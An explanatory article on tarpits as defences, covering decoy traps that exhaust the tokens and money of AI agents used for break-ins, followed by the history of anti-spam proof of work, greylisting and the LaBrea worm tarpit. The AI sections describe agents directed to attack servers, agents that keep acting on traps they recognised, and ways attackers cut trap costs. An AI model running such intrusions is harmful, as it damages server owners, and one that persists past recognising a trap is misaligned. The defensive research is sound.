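# Tarpits and resource exhaustion as defences against autonomous AI agents

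## What a tarpit is, and what an AI agent has to spend

A tarpit is a computer service that prolongs an interaction to make an automated visitor waste time or resources. System administrators built the first ones around 2000 to counter spam and network worms. Since 2024, security researchers have used the technique against AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.

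Suppose a criminal or an authorised tester directs an AI agent to break into a server. The agent logs in to a file service that accepts anonymous visitors and finds folders with names such as "credentials_dump" and "deployment_keys". Each folder it opens contains more folders, because a short program on the server makes up new names at each request and can do so for as long as the requests come. The agent's owner pays a model provider for every step. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a trap of this kind and called it an "agent-tarpit" in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*.

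Other defences work differently. A block refuses the connection, so the visitor loses almost nothing and its operator learns at once to try elsewhere. A rate limit still serves the real content but allows fewer requests per minute, so a visitor that waits gets everything it came for. A decoy is any fake service, file or credential that a defender places for an intruder to find. Honeypots are decoy systems used mainly to observe an intruder's tools and methods, though they also waste the intruder's time. A canary is a decoy that raises an alert when somebody reads or uses it, and the visitor may lose nothing by touching one. A tarpit offers no real content and works without an observer, but it fails if the visitor leaves. Defenders can combine these methods. The fake folder tree is both a decoy and a tarpit, and it is also a honeypot if the defender studies the agent's requests.

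### The agent loop

The resources a tarpit can waste depend on how its visitor works. LaBrea, which Tom Liston wrote in 2001 to counter worms, held a scanner's network connections open, but an AI agent runs short of other resources.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Attacking agents run the same loop, with port scanners and exploit kits among their tools. Pasquini and colleagues describe the attacking loop as ending when the agent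 reaches its objective or uses up its allotted rounds or time.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the tools, keeps the history and enforces limits, so much of what a trap can achieve depends on it. The model receives text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word and are the units by which providers usually bill. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the window for one of its largest models is 1,050,000 tokens. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request and fill its window, so the harness also has to manage that space.

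An agent's budget is whatever it may use before it stops. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of decoys for agents that attack websites, defines the budget as a finite number of tool calls. This makes experiments easy to score, but it counts a call that returns ten words the same as one that returns ten thousand, even though the two do quite different damage to the agent.

### Context, money and time

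A long context can make an agent less reliable well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as tokens accumulate. The post attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind these models, which relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Models have also trained mostly on shorter sequences. The decline is gradual, and milder in some models than in others. An attacking agent that found a password at step 12 may therefore fail to recall it after reading 40,000 tokens of invented folder names. A trap that targets context returns as much plausible text per request as it can, such as thousands of folder names or long fake logs. Anthropic's post is about agents in general, though, and doesn't measure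 how much junk text it takes to make a break-in fail.

An attacker pays for each token the model processes, or uses computing time instead if they run the model on their own hardware. Large listings use up this budget too, as do small listings over many steps, because the harness resends the history at each step. Text that prompts the model to reason at length costs more per token, since providers charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens written and $4 per million read.

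An agent loses time by waiting and by taking extra steps. A server that sends its reply slowly makes the agent wait, while the endless folder tree answers promptly but adds steps. Waiting alone does little to an AI agent, because the model processes no tokens while a command hangs, and the harness can cut the wait short, as the shell tool in Codex can with its timeout setting. The attacker can also run other agents in the meantime. Delay matters more when the attacker has to act before something else happens, such as a patch being installed or an already alerted security team responding. Proof of work, a computation that a visitor must complete before the server answers, also takes time and some processor work on the visitor's own machine, but uses hardly any tokens.

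### What a hundred steps cost

Because the harness resends everything, the bill grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the starting prompt is s tokens long and each step adds r tokens, counting both the model's command and the trap's reply. Step 1 reads s tokens, step 2 reads s + r, and step n reads s + (n − 1)r. Added up, n steps read

ns + r·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With s = 5,000, r = 2,000 and n = 100, the first term is 500,000 and the second 9.9 million, which makes 10.4 million tokens. At $4 per million, that is $41.60. All the new text in the run came to about 200,000 tokens, so the agent's owner paid for it some fifty times over.

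A defender adds more to the bill by keeping the agent longer than by sending more text per step. Doubling r roughly doubles the bill, while doubling n nearly quadruples it, to 40.8 million tokens and $163. Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, which the agent in this example would reach at its 135th step. The model's own output adds little here. At the Opus 5.5 rate, 300 tokens of commands and reasoning per step cost 60 cents over the whole run.

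An agent with a well-built harness pays less than $41.60, however, because of prompt caching. Each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end, so the provider can store its work on the repeated part and reuse it. Bolin writes that with caching, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The saving depends on an exact match from the start of the prompt, so Codex avoids editing earlier messages where it can. For example, when the working directory changes, it adds a new message instead of editing the old one.

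Providers still charge for cached tokens, at a discount. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list sets cached reads at a tenth of the input price for GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth for the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. In the example, the agent writes 203,000 tokens to the cache and reads about 10.2 million from it, which costs $3.05 on Opus 5.5, roughly a fourteenth of the uncached bill. That bill still includes a term that grows with the square of n, charged at a twentieth of the input price.

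The table shows the input cost of the same run on several models, using list prices from late November 2026 and the same token counts for each model.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | 100 steps, no caching | 100 steps, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $104.00 | $5.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $104.00 | $12.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $41.60 | $3.05 |
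| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $20.80 | $1.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $1.04 | $0.13 |

The choice of model matters even more than the discount. An attacker who can do the job with GPT-6 Luna loses 13 cents.

A slow trap could in principle remove the caching discount. If the server held each reply for six minutes, Anthropic's five-minute cache would expire between steps, and the harness would have to write the entire history to the cache again each time, at $5 per million tokens on Opus 5.5. The run would then cost $52, more than it would without caching. But the attacker can avoid most of that cost by using Anthropic's one-hour cache, which is sold at twice the input price. The bill then rises only from $3.05 to $3.66, although the run takes ten hours.

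Measurements of working agents fit this arithmetic fairly well. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Input, not output, drove the cost. In a closer study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, despite the discount. In the one run they traced round by round, the cost jumped when the agent added new material to its context, such as a file it had just opened or the output of a test, and a trap supplies new material of this sort.

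The other large saving comes from shortening the history. In compaction, the harness has the model summarise the conversation once it passes some length, then continues from the summary. Codex does this automatically. A lighter method, documented on Anthropic's *Context editing* page, deletes old tool results when the history passes a set threshold. Suppose the agent in the example compacts its history into a 2,000-token summary every 25 steps. It then reads about 3.2 million tokens instead of 10.4 million, and with caching the run costs about $1.80, including writing the summaries. The prompt never exceeds 57,000 tokens, so a second hundred steps cost about as much as the first. Pasquini and colleagues saw similar differences among three agents in their trap. The agent that resent its recent results in full cost more than one that summarised them, and an agent that cut its prompt off at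 a fixed length was especially cheap to run.

Anthropic warns that a summary can drop a detail whose importance only appears later. Deleting old results changes the early part of the prompt, which breaks the exact match that caching needs, so it makes sense to delete rarely and in bulk. For long tasks, Anthropic also recommends having the agent keep notes outside the context window and use sub-agents, which work in a separate context and return only a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a sub-agent gets lost in a fake folder tree, the agent's owner still pays for the tokens, but only a short report enters the main agent's context.

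### The cost ratio and three conditions

The cost ratio is what a trap costs the trapped party divided by what it costs the defender. When a short program invents the folder names, each request costs the defender almost nothing, so even a loss of $1.80 gives a very high ratio. If a language model writes the content, the ratio can fall below one. Having Opus 5.5 compose a hundred 2,000-token listings would cost the defender $4 in output alone, more than the $3.05 the trapped agent pays to read them. GPT-6 Luna could write the same amount for 10 cents. Wang and colleagues judged a powerful model too expensive and too slow for most websites, so they trained a small one to write their decoys.

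For a tarpit to protect anything by waste, the agent must enter it, must stay, and must lose more than the defender spends.

An agent may not enter a tarpit if it can also reach the real service. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that AgentSnare and a similar system leave the real vulnerable path reachable, so the asset is safe only while the agent prefers the bait.

How long an agent stays in a trap matters because an attack may need very few steps. An agent that has 100 tool calls and needs ten of them to break in can lose 80 to a trap and still succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the share of all tool calls that the decoy absorbs and the share of actions that remain inside it after the agent first enters. There is some evidence that agents may stay too long. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all their models solved with 100 that none did, and the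 models generally used more tokens on the unsolved ones. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. They think one likely reason is that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. Even agents that recognise a trap may not leave it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. But Bai and colleagues studied coding tasks and models from 2025, and a harness can end any run after a fixed number of steps, whatever the model does.

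The comparison of losses has to include the defender's work in building and running the trap, and any harm to harmless agents that enter it. Even when the ratio of the attacker's loss to the defender's is high, the attacker's loss may be trivial. If a trap costs the defender a tenth of a cent and the attacker $1.80, the ratio is 1,800, but an attacker who expects thousands of dollars from the break-in has little reason to care.

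## 1992 to 2004: charging and delaying senders of spam

Computer scientists and system administrators first tried defences of this kind against spammers. Sending one more message cost a spammer almost nothing, so a campaign could be profitable even if hardly anyone replied. Some defenders wanted the sender's computer to do a small computation for each message, and others made it wait.

### A price in computing time

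In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making senders spend computing time on each message, after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. In their scheme, the sender's computer calculates a function of the message, the time and the destination, and sends the answer with the message. The recipient's mail program discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. The function must take moderate effort to compute, and the answer must be easy to check. Computing it for a thousand messages must take about a thousand times as much work as for one, so that bulk senders can't save effort per message. Their simplest candidate was the square root modulo a large prime number. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one, because the recipient only has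 to square the answer.

As an illustration, Dwork and Naor suggested a function that takes ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. One computer could then send at most 8,640 messages a day. This would also stop bulk mail that people wanted, such as a conference's call for papers, so Dwork and Naor allowed exceptions. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut to the function and process approved bulk mail for a fee. Each user could also keep a list of correspondents whose mail needed no computation.

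Hashcash, which Adam Back released in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work, needs no central authority. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a hash, a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. The only practical way to get a hash of a particular form is to keep trying inputs. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) described a simplified version in which the hash must begin with a set number of zero bits, k.

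To stamp an email, the sender's software writes a line with the date, the recipient's address and a random string. It adds a counter to the end and hashes the line. If the hash begins with k zero bits, the line is the stamp. Otherwise, the software changes the counter and tries again. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so a stamp takes 2^k tries on average. The recipient's software hashes the line once and counts the zero bits. It also checks the address, so that a sender can't use one stamp for many recipients, and searches a database of used stamps, so that nobody can use the same one twice.

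The manual page for Debian's *hashcash* program gives this stamp as an example:

1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a

Here k is 24, the date is 6 August 2004, the recipient is "foo" and the last part is the counter. Making this stamp takes an average of 2^24, or 16.8 million, tries. According to the manual, that takes 25 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a fast desktop processor of the time. Checking the stamp takes one try, or less than two millionths of a second at the same speed. Each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, so a stamp with the program's default of 20 bits takes about 1.6 seconds. About one stamp in twenty needs more than three times the average.

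In *hash cash postage implementation*, Back (1997) expected that requiring a 20-bit partial hash collision for each message would put spammers out of business "overnight". He estimated that a million messages would take 100 MIPS-years, or 100 years of work for a machine that runs a million instructions per second. By 2004, a single Pentium 4 could compute the collisions for a million messages in about 18 days.

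The recipient computes one hash and stores a database entry. Making a stamp takes an honest sender 1.6 seconds and requires software that few people had. A recipient who refused unstamped mail would have refused nearly all mail. Adam Back explained in May 2004 that he therefore used stamps to spare honest mail from spam filters and did not require them.

### Making the sender wait

Delaying spammers required no new software on their side. Mail servers exchange short commands and replies, and a reply may run over several lines. Some administrators set their servers to answer suspected spammers one line at a time, with long pauses between lines, so that the sending program kept waiting for the rest of the reply. They called such a server a *teergrube*, German for tar pit. The spamd program in OpenBSD, a free operating system, sent its replies to blacklisted addresses at one character per second.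 It then refused the message with a temporary error, which left the spam in the sender's queue.

Holding a connection open uses a little of the defender's memory. An honest sender is delayed only if its address is on the blacklist by mistake. How much the delay slows a spammer depends on how many connections the sending program can keep open at once. If a message normally takes two seconds and spamd holds the connection for 400, the spammer loses the time it would take to send 200 messages on that connection. A program that can open another connection whenever one gets stuck loses very little time.

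A greylisting server replies with a temporary error when it hasn't seen a particular combination of sending machine's address, sender and recipient before. A proper mail server retries, as the email standard requires. Much spam software moved on to the next address instead, because spammers cared more about volume than about any one delivery. Evan Harris announced the method on an anti-spam mailing list in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003) and reported that it was over 97% effective in his own tests. According to OpenBSD's *Greylisting*, a slide from a talk on spamd, the first wait is typically 30 minutes, and a machine that retries within about four hours can then send freely for about 30 days. OpenBSD's *Greylisting Implementations* notes that spamd has included greylisting since OpenBSD 3.5.

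Greylisting requires the defender to keep a database of senders, and it delays some legitimate mail. *Email Greylisting*, an internet standard (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), lists other problems. Some popular mail servers wait an hour or more before they retry, and a few never do, so their messages are lost. A large provider may retry from a different machine, which the receiving server treats as a new unknown sender. Administrators can exempt known senders, and after a while only a small share of mail is late. But a reply in the *New proposal for spam blocking* thread pointed out that a company sending half a billion messages a day would have to resend many of them and hold them in its queue perhaps 1,000 times longer.

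Spammers could defeat greylisting by retrying delivery, and within weeks someone suspected that they had. In *Some more data points*, Harris (2003) replied to a tester, Scott Nelson, who had seen 515 of 1,102 delivery attempts succeed. Harris asked how many of those were repeats and whether the count included mail that other filters would have stopped, so the figure may be weak evidence that spammers were retrying.

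More than ten years later, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues provided better evidence in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They ran eleven samples of the malware behind 93% of the spam sent by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in 2014. Greylisting stopped every message from the malware families responsible for over 43% of the world's spam. It failed against Kelihos, which sent 36% of botnet spam, because Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, and 300 seconds is the default delay in popular greylisting software. At a university department that used the same delay, only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. The logs didn't separate honest mail from spam, so the delay to honest senders is uncertain.

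### How high the price would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how much computation proof of work would have to demand of senders to stop spam, then checked whether honest senders could do that much.

Laurie and Clayton first calculated how much legitimate email each computer sent. Market researchers estimated that 72 billion emails were sent each day in mid-2004, of which 65% were spam. The other 25 billion, spread over about 260 million computers, came to roughly 100 per computer. Laurie and Clayton exempted mailing lists from proof of work, which lowered the average to about 60.

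A spammer who bought computers would spend about a dollar a day on each one for hardware, electricity and connection, and might want another dollar in profit. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day, so a puzzle that took just over two seconds to solve would make the business unattractive. But spammers could raise their rates. They had once charged 0.1 cents, and with about three sales per 100,000 messages, an advertiser would spend $33 per sale at that rate, which somebody selling mortgage leads at $50 each could afford. The spammer would then need to send only 2,000 messages a day from each computer to earn the same amount, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

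A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average honest computer sends, but spammers would buy fast machines while honest people would use what they had. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor had designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* they still measured a fourfold difference between a slow television set-top box and a fast workstation, which cut the margin from 33 times to about eight.

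Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would steal the computing time. The MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean about three million infected computers worldwide. They assumed that spammers controlled one million. Each computer would have to send 47,000 messages a day to keep up the existing volume of spam. Hashcash's default stamp took 1.6 seconds to compute, so a hijacked Pentium 4 could stamp 55,000 messages a day, and the spam could have continued as before.

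Bringing spam down to 1% of honest mail required each message to take 346 seconds of computation, which would limit a hijacked computer to 250 messages a day. That limit is only about four times the number the average honest computer sent. If spammers had controlled three million computers, the same requirement would have let through three times as much spam. Cutting spam to one per thousand honest messages would have required a limit of 25 a day, fewer than the average honest computer sent.

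Many honest senders were well above average. Laurie and Clayton counted the mail that about 50,000 of the provider's customers sent on one weekday. Most sent fewer than 60 messages, but 1.56% sent more than 240 and 0.62% sent more than 480. An hourly limit would have affected more customers, because many people switched their computers on, wrote their mail and switched them off, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night. The 346-second puzzle allows about 11 messages an hour, and 13% of customers would have reached that limit.

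The inputs are rough, and the sending data come from one provider on one day. Laurie and Clayton's first version, from May 2004, contained an arithmetic error and put the average for honest senders at 75. But they were looking for a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders and spammers could bear, and they found a factor of four or eight. Better data would have had to change the result by a very large amount to make the scheme workable.

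### Charging by reputation

The calculation covers schemes in which every sender does proof of work for every message. Back objected that it left out schemes that require work only when a sender first contacts someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test pure proof of work, and that first-contact schemes brought many complications. The calculation also left out Dwork and Naor's original proposal, which exempted a list of correspondents.

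Liu and Camp (2006) gave the fullest reply to Laurie and Clayton in *Proof of Work can Work*. They accepted Laurie and Clayton's figures but made the required computing time depend on the sender's record. In their simpler design, a new address must compute for 350 seconds per message. After 14 messages without detected spam, the requirement falls to ten seconds. One detected spam raises it to 350 seconds again for the next 14 messages. Liu and Camp simulated this design with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail. Spammers had to compute for an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders for 52, so an honest computer could send more than 1,600 messages a day.

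The design doesn't need such a good filter to slow spammers down. Even if the filter catches only 30% of spam, the chance that 14 spam messages in a row escape is below 1%. In a longer paper, *When Proof of Work Works* (2006), Liu and Camp likewise found that the catch rate had little effect on how much computing a spammer had to do. False alarms have a large effect on everyone else. If the filter flags 1% of honest mail, an honest sender has a 13% chance that at least one of their last 14 messages triggered the longer computation. If it flags 5%, the chance is 51%, and the average computation for an honest message rises to about 184 seconds. A newcomer also has to compute for 82 minutes to send their first 14 messages, and the owner of a hijacked computer has to do the longer computation for their own mail because of the spam sent from it.

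In theory, Liu and Camp's scheme answers the objection that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers must also stop busy honest senders, provided that false alarms stay rare. But it depends on a spam filter and a record of every sender, and a recipient who has both can already block most spam without puzzles. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring puzzles only for messages that look like spam, which also relies on a filter. Clayton (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, wrote that nobody had implemented Liu and Camp's idea, because it lacked the simplicity of an email that carries its own proof.

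Greylisting did better in practice because it required senders to queue and retry messages, which honest mail servers already did and most spam software did not. Proof of work required processor time, and Levine (2025), in *anti-spam WKBIs, Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, recalled that criminals with botnets had far more of it than honest senders. Website operators took up proof of work again in 2025, against AI crawlers. An attacker who runs an AI agent on a stolen account leaves somebody else with the bill, much as spammers did by using botnets. Such defences work only if the burden falls on the abuser and honest users barely notice it.

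## 2001 to 2014: tarpits against worms and network scanners

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) counted more than 359,000 computers that Code Red infected in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 machines a minute. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that had been public for a month.

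Each infected machine ran 99 scanning threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Every thread picked one of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses at random, tried to connect to a web server there and, if one answered, sent it the worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the growth with an equation from the study of epidemics:

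da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, t is the time in hours, and K is the number of machines that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth slows as a rises because more probes reach machines that are already infected. A K of 1.8 fitted the July data, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 23 minutes at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gave a longer doubling time of 37 minutes. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. By then, owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines, and K was about 0.7.

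Tom Liston ran a network that the Code Red worm was scanning constantly. In *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, he recalls that most of the ways he could think of to stop the worm were illegal, but he thought he could slow it down. He used only 20 to 30% of his addresses, and nobody had a legitimate reason to contact the rest. On 31 July, he suggested on a security mailing list that a small program could answer for the unused addresses and keep the worm waiting. Mihnea Stoenescu tried this on a block of 254 addresses and reported on 2 August that it worked. Liston released LaBrea later that month, and in his announcement he borrowed the word *teergrube* from mail administrators.

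### How LaBrea holds a connection

LaBrea first has to claim the unused IP addresses. When a packet arrives for a machine on the local network, the router uses the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) to broadcast a request for the hardware address of that machine's network card. If no machine has the IP address, no reply comes and the router repeats the request. LaBrea monitors these broadcasts, and when a request has gone unanswered for three seconds, it replies with the hardware address of a card that doesn't exist. The router then sends all packets for the unused IP address to that hardware address, and LaBrea picks them up from the network.

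On a switched network, a reply travels only to the machine that asked for it, so LaBrea may miss a real machine's reply and claim an address that is in use. Haig (2002), in *LaBrea*, describes an option that prevents this by having LaBrea send a matching request of its own and wait for the answer.

Next, LaBrea accepts the worm's connection. Web servers communicate over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which opens each connection with three packets. The visitor sends a SYN packet to request a connection, the server accepts with a SYN/ACK, and the visitor confirms with an ACK. LaBrea answers every SYN with a SYN/ACK, whatever service the visitor requests. The worm's thread now has a working connection and tries to send its attack.

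Each TCP packet also carries a receive window, the number of bytes its sender is ready to accept. This lets a busy machine slow down the other side. LaBrea advertises a window of ten bytes. Code Red needed to send about 4,000, so its thread could send only a tiny part of the attack. The first version of LaBrea then ignored everything that followed, and the infected machine kept resending until its operating system gave up.

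On 6 September 2001, Liston added a mode that holds the connection for longer. When the ten bytes arrive, LaBrea acknowledges them and sets the window to zero. TCP then requires the sender to keep the connection open and periodically send a small packet, called a window probe, to check whether the window has grown. LaBrea answers every probe with another zero window. On Windows 95 and Windows NT 3.51, the time between probes grows to four minutes. Haig wrote that the connection lasts until one of the two machines is shut down, but Alt, Beverly and Dainotti (2014), in *Uncovering Network Tarpits with Degreaser*, found that most operating systems eventually close it. Even then, LaBrea ignores the closing packet, so the trapped machine has to keep its record of the connection a little longer.

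LaBrea keeps no such records, so it needs very few resources to run. Haig gives Liston's figure of 1,215 bytes per hour for each thread in the long-lasting mode, or 2.7 bits per second. At that rate, a 56-kilobit modem line could hold about 20,000 threads.

The first version of LaBrea already did well by this measure. Blanchard (2001), in *RE: LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, quoted Liston's announcement in full on a mailing list for network operators. Liston had run LaBrea on 50 addresses, using an old Pentium PC with no hard disk. In ten minutes it caught 54 connections and held them for an average of 1 minute and 41 seconds, which used up about an hour and a half of the worm's scanning time. A different scanner, running on Linux, stayed connected for 24 minutes and sent only 170 bytes.

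### How many addresses it would take

A tarpit catches only the threads that happen to probe it. If LaBrea runs on a block of 65,536 addresses, which is as many as a large university might have, it receives one random probe in 65,536. A thread that probes an address every ten seconds would scan for 7.6 days on average before it was caught, while Code Red's July outbreak lasted less than 14 hours.

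The fitted growth rate suggests that Code Red's threads were somewhat slower than that. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 12,000 was a target. An infected machine had to make about 21,500 probes per hour, or six per second, to find 1.8 targets per hour. Each of its 99 threads therefore made one probe every 17 seconds, which raises the average time to capture to 12.6 days. Capturing one thread slows the machine by only about 1%, since the other 98 keep scanning.

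Stoenescu had estimated that his 254 addresses used up 15 minutes of the worm's time every minute, which means they kept about 15 threads stuck at any moment. At the end of the July outbreak, the infected machines had about 35.5 million threads in total.

But many networks could run LaBrea at once. eWeek's *LaBrea Makes Life Sticky for Net Worms* said that companies running it were helping to protect the whole internet, and that worms would spread less easily if enough networks ran it. The same figures give an estimate of how many networks would have been enough.

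Suppose that tarpits hold every thread they catch for good. Let r be the number of probes a thread makes per hour, N the number of vulnerable machines and T the number of tarpit addresses. A thread finds rN/2^32 victims per hour, and each victim starts 99 new threads. The same thread falls into a tarpit at a rate of rT/2^32 per hour. Early in the outbreak, the number of free threads grows at a rate of

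r(99N − T)/2^32

per thread per hour. The worm can't spread if T is greater than 99N. The probing rate r makes no difference to this threshold, because a faster worm finds victims and tarpits sooner in equal measure. For N = 359,000, the threshold is about 35.5 million tarpit addresses, or 0.8% of all the addresses on the internet.

| Tarpit blocks of 65,536 addresses | Average time until a thread is caught | Time for the worm to double |
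|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 23 minutes |
| 1 | 12.6 days | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 30 hours | 24 minutes |
| 100 | 3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 300 | 1 hour | 52 minutes |
| 543 | 33 minutes | The worm doesn't spread |

A single large network running LaBrea would have delayed each doubling by less than three seconds. Several hundred networks of that size could have stopped the worm, but only if their tarpits had been running before it appeared. That number is a minimum, because Moore and Shannon's count of infected machines leaves out any they didn't see.

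A tarpit could do more against worms that favoured nearby addresses. Code Red II, a worm unrelated to Code Red that appeared on 4 August 2001, chose three-eighths of its targets from the infected machine's own block of 65,536 addresses. If LaBrea held 1,000 addresses in that block, it would receive about one probe in 175, and a thread probing every ten seconds would be stuck within half an hour on average. LaBrea also logs the address of each machine it traps. Administrators could use the log to find infected computers on their own network, which was probably more useful to a single organisation than slowing the worm.

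### How worms and scanners escaped

The threshold of 0.8% assumes that tarpits hold threads permanently. A thread that escapes after 1 minute and 41 seconds, as in Liston's first test, loses only the time it needs for about six ordinary probes. Tarpits would then have had to occupy about a fifth of all internet addresses to halve Code Red's scanning rate. Windows NT, which many of the infected machines ran, gave up on silent connections quickly, and a worm writer could set an even shorter limit. A thread that gave up after ten seconds would lose less time in a tarpit than an average probe takes. Patrick Greenwell's response to the announcement, which Meyer (2001) quoted in the same mailing-list thread as Blanchard, began with "Yawn" and pointed out that somebody would simply add a timeout.

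Like a spammer's program, a scanner can keep many connections open at once. Code Red used 99 threads to do this, but each took up memory and processor time even while waiting, which limited how many a machine could run. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a better design would send many requests without waiting for each reply. A SYN packet takes only 40 bytes, so even a poor internet connection could carry more than 100 probes per second.

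A stateless scanner sends SYN packets as fast as its line allows and keeps no record of them. A separate part of the program handles any SYN/ACK that comes back, so the scanner sends only one packet to an address that never answers and doesn't wait for a reply. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm could work this way over TCP, although its author would have to write code to build the packets instead of using the operating system's ordinary functions.

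Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software over the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which lets a program send a packet without a handshake. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine sent to one random address after another without waiting for replies. LaBrea couldn't trap it, because UDP has no connection to hold open and no receive window. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets per second on average, compared with roughly six probes per second for Code Red. Slammer reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to block its packets within the hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

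Empty addresses were still useful for observation. The most accurate record of Slammer's first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received. Moore and colleagues call that network a tarpit, but it could not slow Slammer.

Later researchers looked for weaknesses in the malware's own code that a standard timeout might not protect against. Walla and Rossow's *MALPITY* proposed finding such weaknesses automatically. Griffioen's *Could you clean up the Internet with a Pit of Tar* identified one in the stateless scanning routine of Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks routers, cameras and similar devices. A single tarpit that exploited it could trap thousands of devices, and in simulations a few thousand tarpits were enough to contain the malware, far fewer than the millions of addresses needed against Code Red. However, the trap works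 only on programs that share the flaw.

### Slowing the infected machine at its source

LaBrea can act only after a worm contacts it. Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed a program that would run on the computers a worm might infect and limit what they could send. In *Throttling Viruses*, he noted that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to the same ones.

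*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle. It keeps a list of the last five addresses the computer contacted and allows further connections to them immediately. Connections to any other address join a queue, and the throttle releases one address from the queue each second. A person opening a web page might notice a short delay at most. A worm fills the queue much faster than the throttle empties it, and once 100 packets are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections.

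In a test on an isolated network, the throttle stopped a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. Code Red tried new addresses more slowly, at six per second, so the queue would take about 20 seconds to fill, and the worm would reach about 25 addresses before the throttle cut it off. Since only one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, the infected machine would almost certainly infect no others. By comparison, a tarpit on 65,536 addresses would take about three hours on average to catch the first of Code Red's 99 threads. Twycross and Williamson also built a UDP version that counts each packet to a new address as a connection attempt, so it could in principle have held back Slammer too.

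It is hard to get enough people to install a throttle, because it protects other people's computers and not their own, which the worm has already infected. Twycross and Williamson found that throttling substantially reduced the spread when 75% of machines had it. A worm with full control of a machine could also turn the throttle off, unless the throttle ran on a separate gateway, which the design allows. LaBrea needed far fewer participants, at least in theory, and an administrator could set it up without changing anyone else's computer.

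### The withdrawal of LaBrea in 2003

Liston stopped distributing LaBrea from his website on 15 April 2003. He lived in Illinois, where a four-month-old law banned creating a device that could disrupt a communication service without the provider's express permission. The law also banned concealing a communication's origin or destination from the provider or any lawful party. Hulme (2003), in *Security Developer Snared In Legal Tar Pit*, reported that LaBrea technically did both. A violation involving 10 or more devices was a felony, and one involving 50 or more could bring five years in prison. Victims could also sue for between $250 and $10,000 per device, and a computer with the software installed might count as a device.

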